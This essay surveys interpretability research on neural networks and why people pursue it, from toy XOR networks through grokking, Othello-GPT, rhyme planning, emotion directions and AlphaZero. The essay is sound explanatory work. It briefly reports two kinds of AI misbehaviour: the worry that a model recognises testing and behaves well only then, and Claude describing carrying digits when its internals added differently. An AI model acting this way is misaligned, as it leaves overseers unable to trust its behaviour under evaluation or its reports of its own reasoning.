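# Why understanding the inside of neural networks matters: curiosity, reliability, efficiency and fairness

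## What would it mean to understand a neural network, and why do people want to?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages, play board games and write text. Their makers set the weights by training, in which an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the network does well on a large collection of examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The makers choose the examples and the procedure but not the method that the finished network uses, and they usually do not know what that method is.

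Interpretability is the study of what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Some people pursue it out of curiosity. Others hope it will make models more reliable, cheaper to build and run, or fairer. Whether it can depends partly on what counts as understanding, so it helps to start with a network small enough to understand completely.

### A network with two hidden neurons

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.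 After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations still depend on the input.

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a network that computes "exclusive or". There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the simplest type cannot do this. Two hidden neurons and an output neuron can:

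h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h₁ counts the inputs that are on. The neuron h₂ is active only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count.

Jurafsky and Martin simply stipulated these weights. In a real network, training starts from more or less random weights and runs the network on an example. A formula called the loss measures how far the output was from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and the procedure nudges every weight accordingly. Repeat this enough times and the outputs become good. Nothing in the procedure mentions counting or cancelling. Any weights that give the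 right outputs will do, and there are always many. Here is another set:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

This network compares its inputs, while the textbook's network counts them. Both give the same output on all four rows of the table, so no test on zeros and ones could distinguish them. But when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, the counting network outputs 0 and the comparing network outputs 3. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models, which may behave identically on a test while using very different computations. One computation may be sound and another a brittle shortcut that relies on a cue that happens to predict the right answer in the test data.

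### Why reading the numbers is not enough

The counting network has nine numbers in it, including biases, and a patient reader can see what each is for. Large models have billions, and their makers can print out every one and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an early statement of the puzzle that researchers can know an artificial network's full wiring, the activity of every neuron and the entire history of training, and still be unclear about what it would mean to understand the network.

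In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines well enough to teach them. The millions of weights in the trained network describe it completely, yet "neither we, nor anyone we know" has a grasp of how it works. In their view, this description is not compact enough to understand. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody knows such a short list for Go, and however many rules one writes down, adding more would still improve play a good deal. Attempts to shrink networks that classify photographs had stalled at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken versions were not readable. Lillicrap and Kording attributed this to the complexity of the world. Balloons,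 for example, are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, and no short principle generates facts like these. They advised understanding a network through its design, its objective and its learning rule.

Others were less ready to give up on understanding the trained network. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that only certain sets of weights let a network perform well, so those sets may share essential properties that would make a shorter description possible. Lillicrap and Kording also accepted that some "intermediate language" might exist, though nobody had yet found one. Their argument is strongest against a complete account. A network that stores thousands of facts about balloons may be hard to summarize as a whole, but the way it does one particular thing, such as adding two numbers, could still be quite simple.

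### The tools

Much of the search for shorter descriptions is called mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a network's internal parts and intervene on them to test what they cause. The two small networks can illustrate most of the field's recurring terms.

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents internally. In the counting network, the neuron h₂ alone represents the feature "both inputs are on". No single neuron represents the feature "exactly one input is on", but the combination h₁ − 2h₂ does. Such a fixed combination is called a direction in the network's activations, and researchers look for many features in this form. The overview *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of a curve detector in an image network, which is active when the picture contains a curve.

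A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The path from the inputs through h₂ to the output is a circuit that cancels the output when both inputs are on. In image networks, curve detectors feed later neurons that represent more complex shapes.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. On the hidden layer of the comparing network, a probe could tell whether x₁ or x₂ was on, because a different neuron is active in each case. But the output neuron just adds the two activations and makes no use of the difference. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, and leaves open whether it matters. (In the counting network the same probe would fail: both cases produce the same hidden activations, 1 and 0.)

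*Ablation* means removing or neutralising an internal part to see what changes. Setting h₂ to zero in the counting network changes the output for two active inputs from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three rows unchanged. This is good evidence that h₂ does the cancelling and nothing else.

*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. In the counting network, the hidden activations are (1, 0) when one input is on and (2, 1) when both are on, a difference of (1, 1). Adding that difference when only one input is on changes the output from 1 to 0, as if both were on. Researchers have steered language models towards or away from refusing requests in the same way, but Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

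Many neurons in large models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated, a difficulty that these toy networks are too small to show. This may happen because the network stores more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). A *sparse autoencoder* addresses the difficulty with a second network, trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. If one neuron is active both for legal prose and for recipes, the list would ideally hold a separate entry for each. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the sparse autoencoder to a microscope. Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from language models, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls them a valuable tool, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be illusory or have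 no causal effect on what the model does.

### Predicting, explaining, and knowing the mechanism

People who complain that nobody understands neural networks can mean rather different things.

They may mean that nobody can predict what a network will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a test in which people are given an explanation and an input and try to state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a stricter standard of transparency called simulatability, which a model meets if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every step in a reasonable time. Meeting this standard depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton noted that a compact neural network could pass where a deep decision tree or an unwieldy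 list of rules would fail. People can sometimes predict a network's output without looking inside it. The four-row table gives the correct output of both small networks when the inputs are zeros and ones, but it doesn't cover other inputs, such as 3.

Or they may want to know why the model gave one particular answer, as a rejected loan applicant would. For the exclusive-or networks, an explanation might be that the output was 0 because both inputs were on, and that switching either one off would have made it 1. This is correct and useful, but it is equally true of the counting network and the comparing network, so it doesn't show which method produced the answer. For image classifiers, a common explanation is the saliency map, which marks the pixels whose change would most affect the output. Lipton pointed out that such a map holds only for the one image, and that changing a single pixel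 may produce a very different map. He also described a system that gave verbal explanations, in which one model chose moves in a game and another learned to produce the sort of reasons that human players give. Those reasons could be plausible without describing how the first model chose.

Knowing the mechanism means knowing which internal parts do what, and having checked this by intervening on them. Only this knowledge can distinguish the counting network from the comparing one before anyone thinks to try a 3. For large models, though, it is not necessarily better than other kinds of understanding. Barez and colleagues observe that an analysis may identify one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and that even a confirmed mechanism does not guarantee control over it. A partial account of the mechanism can easily give worse predictions than behavioural testing, which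 judges a model only by its outputs.

### What people want from interpretability

Lipton's main complaint in his paper was that researchers were asserting the value of interpretability without saying what it was for. He counted five goals among the reasons they did give: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Lipton argued that if trust means confidence that a model performs well, then good accuracy figures should be enough and "interpretability would serve no purpose". Trust might instead mean a willingness to hand over control, which depends on where a model errs as well as how often. People lose nothing by relying on a model that fails only on cases where they fail too. Lipton used "causality" for the hope that associations inside a model will suggest causes that scientists can then test by experiment. Transferability is the hope that a model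 will still work when conditions change. His example was a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If hospitals used the model to decide who gets treatment, those patients would lose the care that had kept them alive. A diagnostic model can be informative without revealing how it works, for example by showing a doctor similar past cases. When courts use scores that estimate the chance of reoffending, accuracy gives little assurance that the scores don't discriminate by race, so people ask to see the reasons behind them.

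Lipton called these motives "diverse and occasionally discordant", and concluded that the word interpretability referred to several concepts at once. Some of the motives do conflict. A model simple enough to win doctors' trust may predict less well, which would be worse for the patients whose care it was supposed to improve. An explanation tuned to satisfy its audience can hide the discrimination that a fairness audit is looking for. Lipton compared this to admissions offices that attribute their decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguise discrimination. The American credit scoring company FICO chose a simple type of model partly because it was interpretable, and borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more likely to repay. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* lists this kind of gaming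 as one reason not to want an interpretable model.

Lipton suggested that the various demands for interpretability have a common source, a mismatch between the score a model is trained to achieve and what people want from it in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim built their argument on the same mismatch, which they called incompleteness. A good score would be enough if it captured everything people cared about, but nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or every hidden factor that might make a credit model discriminatory. In such cases, a person who can see the model's reasoning can check it against the parts of the goal that the score leaves out.

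Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason about it formally. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave five situations in which the goal itself is incomplete:

- scientific understanding, since there is no formula for what counts as knowledge;
- safety, where complete testing is impossible;
- ethics, where people's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode;
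- objectives that stand in for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims at cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment;
- trade-offs between goals that are each well defined, such as privacy and accuracy.

They thought a system needs no explanation when its mistakes have no serious consequences, or when long experience has shown that it works. Their examples included postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

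The statistician Roger Peng wrote in *When do we need interpretability?* (2017) that opacity seems harmless in a system that recommends films until something goes wrong and somebody has to work out what to change to fix it.

I find a different problem more serious.

Incompleteness explains why people ask for explanations, but explanations may not supply what is missing. An explanation has to be true, and somebody has to recognise in it the flaw that nobody had thought to write down. There are also ways to close the gap without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted that fairness and privacy researchers had turned their goals into formal criteria and made rigorous progress without interpretability. Lipton expected better loss functions and performance measures to close some of the gap.

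### The reasons as surveys of 2026 give them

Ten years after Lipton's paper, the emphasis has changed. Barez and colleagues put safety first, especially the worry that a model may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. This worry is not in Lipton's list or in Doshi-Velez and Kim's. Barez and colleagues also name curiosity as a reason in its own right, along with the chance to learn from a model, since a network that plays chess or Go may have found solutions its developers did not anticipate. The first reason given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is the wish to know how billions of neurons represent information, reason and reach conclusions.

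Zhang and colleagues distinguish the motives most sharply. They write that some research aims to explain a model's workings "for the sake of understanding itself", while other research uses its findings to improve models. They sort more than 200 papers by whether the improvement concerns alignment (in which they include safety and fairness), capability or efficiency. Efficiency is also absent from both older lists.

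Curiosity and practical aims call for different evidence. A discovery about how a network adds numbers satisfies curiosity if it is true, even if nobody can use it. Someone who wants a fairer or cheaper model also needs the discovery to improve the model enough to justify the effort of looking inside. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing explanations on people doing the real job, to see whether those people caught more errors or discriminated less. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a similar shift towards tasks on which researchers can measure whether their methods help with safety problems in current models.

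Such a measurement means little without a comparison to an alternative. A probe that flags bad answers can be compared with a second model that just reads them, and steering with a better prompt or further training. Barez and colleagues say that many earlier studies assumed that understanding a model's mechanisms would make it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. The same doubt applies to efficiency, fairness and every other practical motive for looking inside a network, because a simpler method might have achieved the same gain without that understanding.

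## What has curiosity about networks found so far?

Curiosity is the easiest of the motives to judge by its results, because a discovery can satisfy it without being useful. One such discovery is that the game-playing program AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, arrived at many concepts that human players use.

Networks are also unusually easy to study. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record everything during and after training, and that they know the equations of training because people wrote them. All the parts are visible, so the remaining task, according to the Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, is to explain what they do together in concepts that make sense to people.

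### The microprocessor objection

That task may be most of the work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (the same Kording who, with Lillicrap, later argued that a trained network may have no compact description) tried the methods of brain science on the processor of an early Atari games console, which is simpler than a brain (2017). They had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and could record or disable any of them, whereas brain researchers of the time typically had recordings of a few hundred cells lasting some tens of minutes. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so anyone could check the answers. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and recorded the chip while it started each one.

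They disabled the transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games and not to others. These transistors do simple jobs such as adding bits, and none is specific to a game, but a researcher who didn't know that might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods did little better. The activity of five transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them was directly connected with it. A technique that compresses the whole recording into a few signals did recover the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but knowing that these signals exist does little to explain how the chip computes.

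This counts heavily against recording everything and hoping that general-purpose statistics will find the explanation, but less against looking for a particular mechanism. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step, and that someone who understood binary numbers well might have looked for an adder. They also mentioned a demanding test of understanding: describing a part so accurately that an artificial replacement could do its job. Researchers can arrange all of this with neural networks, including training one to do only a single kind of sum.

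### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that does addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by the prime number 113. Clocks work similarly with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which attention heads move information between positions in the input and neurons process it. This one has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons.

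The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such late generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

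The late jump suggested that the network had found a general method, and Nanda and colleagues worked out, largely by hand, what the method was. The network represents a number a by two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle wa. The constant w is 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Counting from 0 to 113 therefore takes the point round the circle exactly k times and back to where it started. The attention heads and neurons then combine the values for the two inputs according to identities from school trigonometry:

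cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the point for a + b, because turning through one angle and then the other adds the numbers. A full turn changes nothing, so the network needs no further step to remove multiples of 113. Finally, it scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. It does this at several frequencies and adds the scores.

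With 7 in place of 113, the calculation fits on a page. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1 the cosines for 5 and 4 are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is indeed the cosine for 2. (It is also the cosine for 5, which is why the network needs sines as well: the sine is 0.97 for 2 and −0.97 for 5.) The scores cos(2πk(5+4−c)/7) for the seven candidate answers are:

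| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would only repeat these columns. A single wave is highest at the right answer, but at frequency 1 the candidates 1 and 3 still score 0.62, and modulo 113 the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. Adding waves of different frequencies widens the gap, because they all peak only at the right answer. Modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the trained network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

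Some of the evidence for this account comes from inspecting the network directly. The network represents its inputs with numbers that consist almost entirely of six waves, five of which matter later in the network. In the directions that feed the output, the neurons' activations closely match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and single terms of that form account for 93% to 98% of the variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to one frequency.

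Periodic activity alone would not rule out another Donkey Kong transistor, since it might be a by-product of something else. The interventions are stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply, but removing any other frequency did not raise it sharply. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been a slight hindrance. Removing the ten directions that carry the five waves, a cosine and a sine for each, left the network worse than random guessing. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values from a formula, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy stayed the same. The account therefore passes a test close to the replacement test that Jonas and Kording described.

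The mechanism also explains the grokking. Once they knew the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back through training and measured how well the network did with only those frequencies and how well it did without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and did not use them. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit gradually formed, although performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Then, up to about 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The cause seems to be weight decay, a rule in the training procedure that keeps shrinking all the weights. The waves solve the problem with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the shrinking favours them. These networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay.

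The test scores therefore jumped at the end of a long and fairly smooth process that they did not reflect. However, the measures cannot predict when a jump will come, and they apply only to this task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since given a full account for two-layer networks, from the training dynamics to the finished waves. It also divides grokking into three stages, with weight decay removing the frequencies that the final solution doesn't use.

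### The board inside Othello-GPT

Language models are trained on text, and researchers disagree about whether they learn anything about the world it describes or only the statistics of words. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a small version of this question in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer, which they called Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between two of their own. Each move was one of 60 "words" naming a square. The model was not given the board or the rules.

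After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not account for this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues retrained the model without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. But a network can contain information without using it, as with the comparing network and its two hidden neurons. So they altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then checked which moves the model predicted. The model made an average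 of 0.12 mistakes per position, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The probes that worked were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which look for a direction in the activations, had failed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model does represent the board linearly, but the earlier linear probes had used the wrong labels. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the labels swap with every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, against about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". The researchers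 could also change a disc in the model's representation by adding a vector to the activations, which worked at least as well as the earlier, more elaborate method.

The board explains only part of the model's behaviour. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests the model has shortcuts for crowded positions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) cites further investigations that found brittle rules of thumb alongside the board, and it also treats the internal world model as a partial explanation.

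The result holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them. The result may depend on the training data, though. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports a test in which experimenters diverted games from their expected course. A model trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while one trained on real championship games failed at once. Li and colleagues' championship collection held only about 140,000 games, so the amount of data may explain the failure as much as the kind of data does.

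### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, rather than a toy model built for an experiment like Othello-GPT. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to build a stand-in for the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any one time. They then traced which features influence which others on a given input. The stand-in does not reproduce the model exactly, so the tracing only yields hypotheses, which they tested by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

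One of their cases was a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. Because language models write one word (or piece of a word) at a time, they had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", even though that didn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break produced a line with that ending 70% of the time. In the couplet, the same intervention at other positions had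 no effect.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Planning might be absent from the other poems, or the features might have failed to capture it. They also say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment, because the model is proprietary. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) designed a much simpler experiment for models that anyone can download. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference to the activations at a single position. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words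 like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and in most of them steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. To check that the middle of the line prepares for its end, they took the second lines on their own, deleted the last word, and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Steering also works for answers to questions, where applying it at the question mark can change both the noun and the "a" or "an" before it. The evidence that models plan in this modest way is now much better than when it came from a few couplets by one company's model. However, Maar and colleagues also cite several studies in which language models were poor at drawing up explicit plans.

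### Emotion concepts in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts internally, which nobody had asked it to do. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. These directions respond to more than emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the activity along them varied with the dose.

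Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the same procedure would find directions for many other concepts. The emotion directions are interesting because they affect the model's choices. The researchers drew up 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in pairs, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then added an emotion's direction to the activations at the words describing half of the activities. The direction for "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the one for "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, directions that had correlated more strongly with the ratings beforehand tended to shift them more (r = 0.85).

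The researchers call these patterns functional emotions and say explicitly that the patterns do not imply any feeling. They also did not find a lasting emotional state. The directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, regardless of who has it. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict human writing benefits from representing what the people in it feel, and later uses the same representations when it plays the part of an assistant. This seems plausible, but the steering experiments show only that the directions affect the model's choices, not how training produced them.

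### A physics to go with the biology

Explaining how training produces such things would require a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues argue that one is emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. It would predict measurable quantities, such as the loss or the overall shape of the internal representations, from a network's design, data and training rule. They compare the present to the age of steam, when engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of them. The engines prompted the development of thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. They hope that a theory of artificial networks might likewise help explain learning in brains.

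Their evidence is that pieces of such a theory already exist. Without the nonlinear functions in a network's neurons, mathematicians can in some cases solve the equations of training exactly. The solutions show that the network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and more realistic networks often behave similarly. Other results treat a network as infinitely wide, much as the gas laws treat a gas as having infinitely many particles. Such a network either hardly changes its internal representations during training or learns new features, depending on how its weights scale with width.

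Researchers have also measured regularities that they cannot yet fully derive. The loss of large models falls along a smooth power law as computing power, data and size increase, though nobody can reliably predict the exponent in advance. When a network is trained by plain gradient descent with a step size of η, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists have made more progress in explaining why it stops rising than why it rises. Other work explains how to carry training settings over from a small model to a large one, which already saves engineers some trial and error. Networks with different designs also often end up behaving alike. For example, two image generators built differently can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

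Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks, mechanistic interpretability is their biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is their psychology. Learning mechanics is quantitative but too low-level to explain what a feature means. Mechanistic interpretability can explain that, but it remains largely qualitative and relies on human judgement. The two fields could help each other. The waves in the modular addition network gave theorists something definite to explain, and several have since derived such waves from the process of training. In return, theorists might establish when features should take the form of directions, since interpretability researchers mostly assume that they do.

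Sceptics object that people have sought a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent and that theorists can now check their ideas against them quickly. Sceptics also object that the systems theorists can solve are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of the separate parts are useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. This is fair, but it is a smaller claim than their paper's title. The convergence between designs is the most encouraging part of their case, because behaviour common to many networks cannot depend on the details of any one network.

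### Do findings from small networks hold for large ones?

Circuits found in one network often do not appear in others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that even for modular addition, changing the training settings changed the circuit, and simple networks without attention heads used all the available frequencies while transformers used far fewer. Researchers have since turned to looking for a more abstract algorithm that these circuits might share.

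Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in yet another way. When it works out 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found, one pathway estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92, while another establishes that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The last-digit pathway is addition modulo 10, so there is some resemblance to the small network, but its key step looks up the answer in what amounts to a memorised table. (Asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.)

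General findings and methods have done better. Adding a direction to the activations changed a disc in Othello-GPT, a rhyme in models of many sizes and a preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that different models' internal representations become more alike as the models get larger and better. If that held precisely, a discovery about one network would apply to many. But they list it as an open question, because recent work has found that the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity.

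Nanda and colleagues were cautious about their result because analysing one small network had already taken a great deal of manual work, and larger models use larger and more numerous circuits to solve much harder problems. In the Othello experiments, the model trained on random games, which cover the rules evenly, had a more coherent internal board than the one trained on games people had played. Small experiments deliberately use tidy data, so they may make networks look more orderly inside than large models trained on the internet are.

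## Can people learn something new about the world from a model's insides?

Scientists also look inside networks to learn about the subjects they were trained on, such as chess, a disease or the workings of a cell. A network that outperforms experts may have found regularities they don't know, and its outputs may not reveal them. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised him and the commentators. Go players could tell that the move was strong, but not which features of the position had led the program to it, or in which other positions the same idea would work.

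### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess players have the same difficulty with their engines, which they mostly consult about one position at a time. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people already knew in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later searched it for new ones in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

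The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games were likely to contain ideas missing from human play. They ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. The difference is only a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain such ideas.

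To find candidate concepts, they took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, preferred different moves. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations, so for each position there is a line of play that it prefers and there are others that it rejects. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a rejected one. A concept is then a direction v that satisfies

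v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

For example, if the activations were (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 1, 1) on the rejected one, the direction (0, 1, 0) would score them 5 and 1. The method favours directions with few non-zero entries, which keeps out irrelevant information. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the method reverses the inequality.

Many directions found in this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Earlier versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed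 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in the grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games always had the smaller error. This filter removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

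Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

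| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

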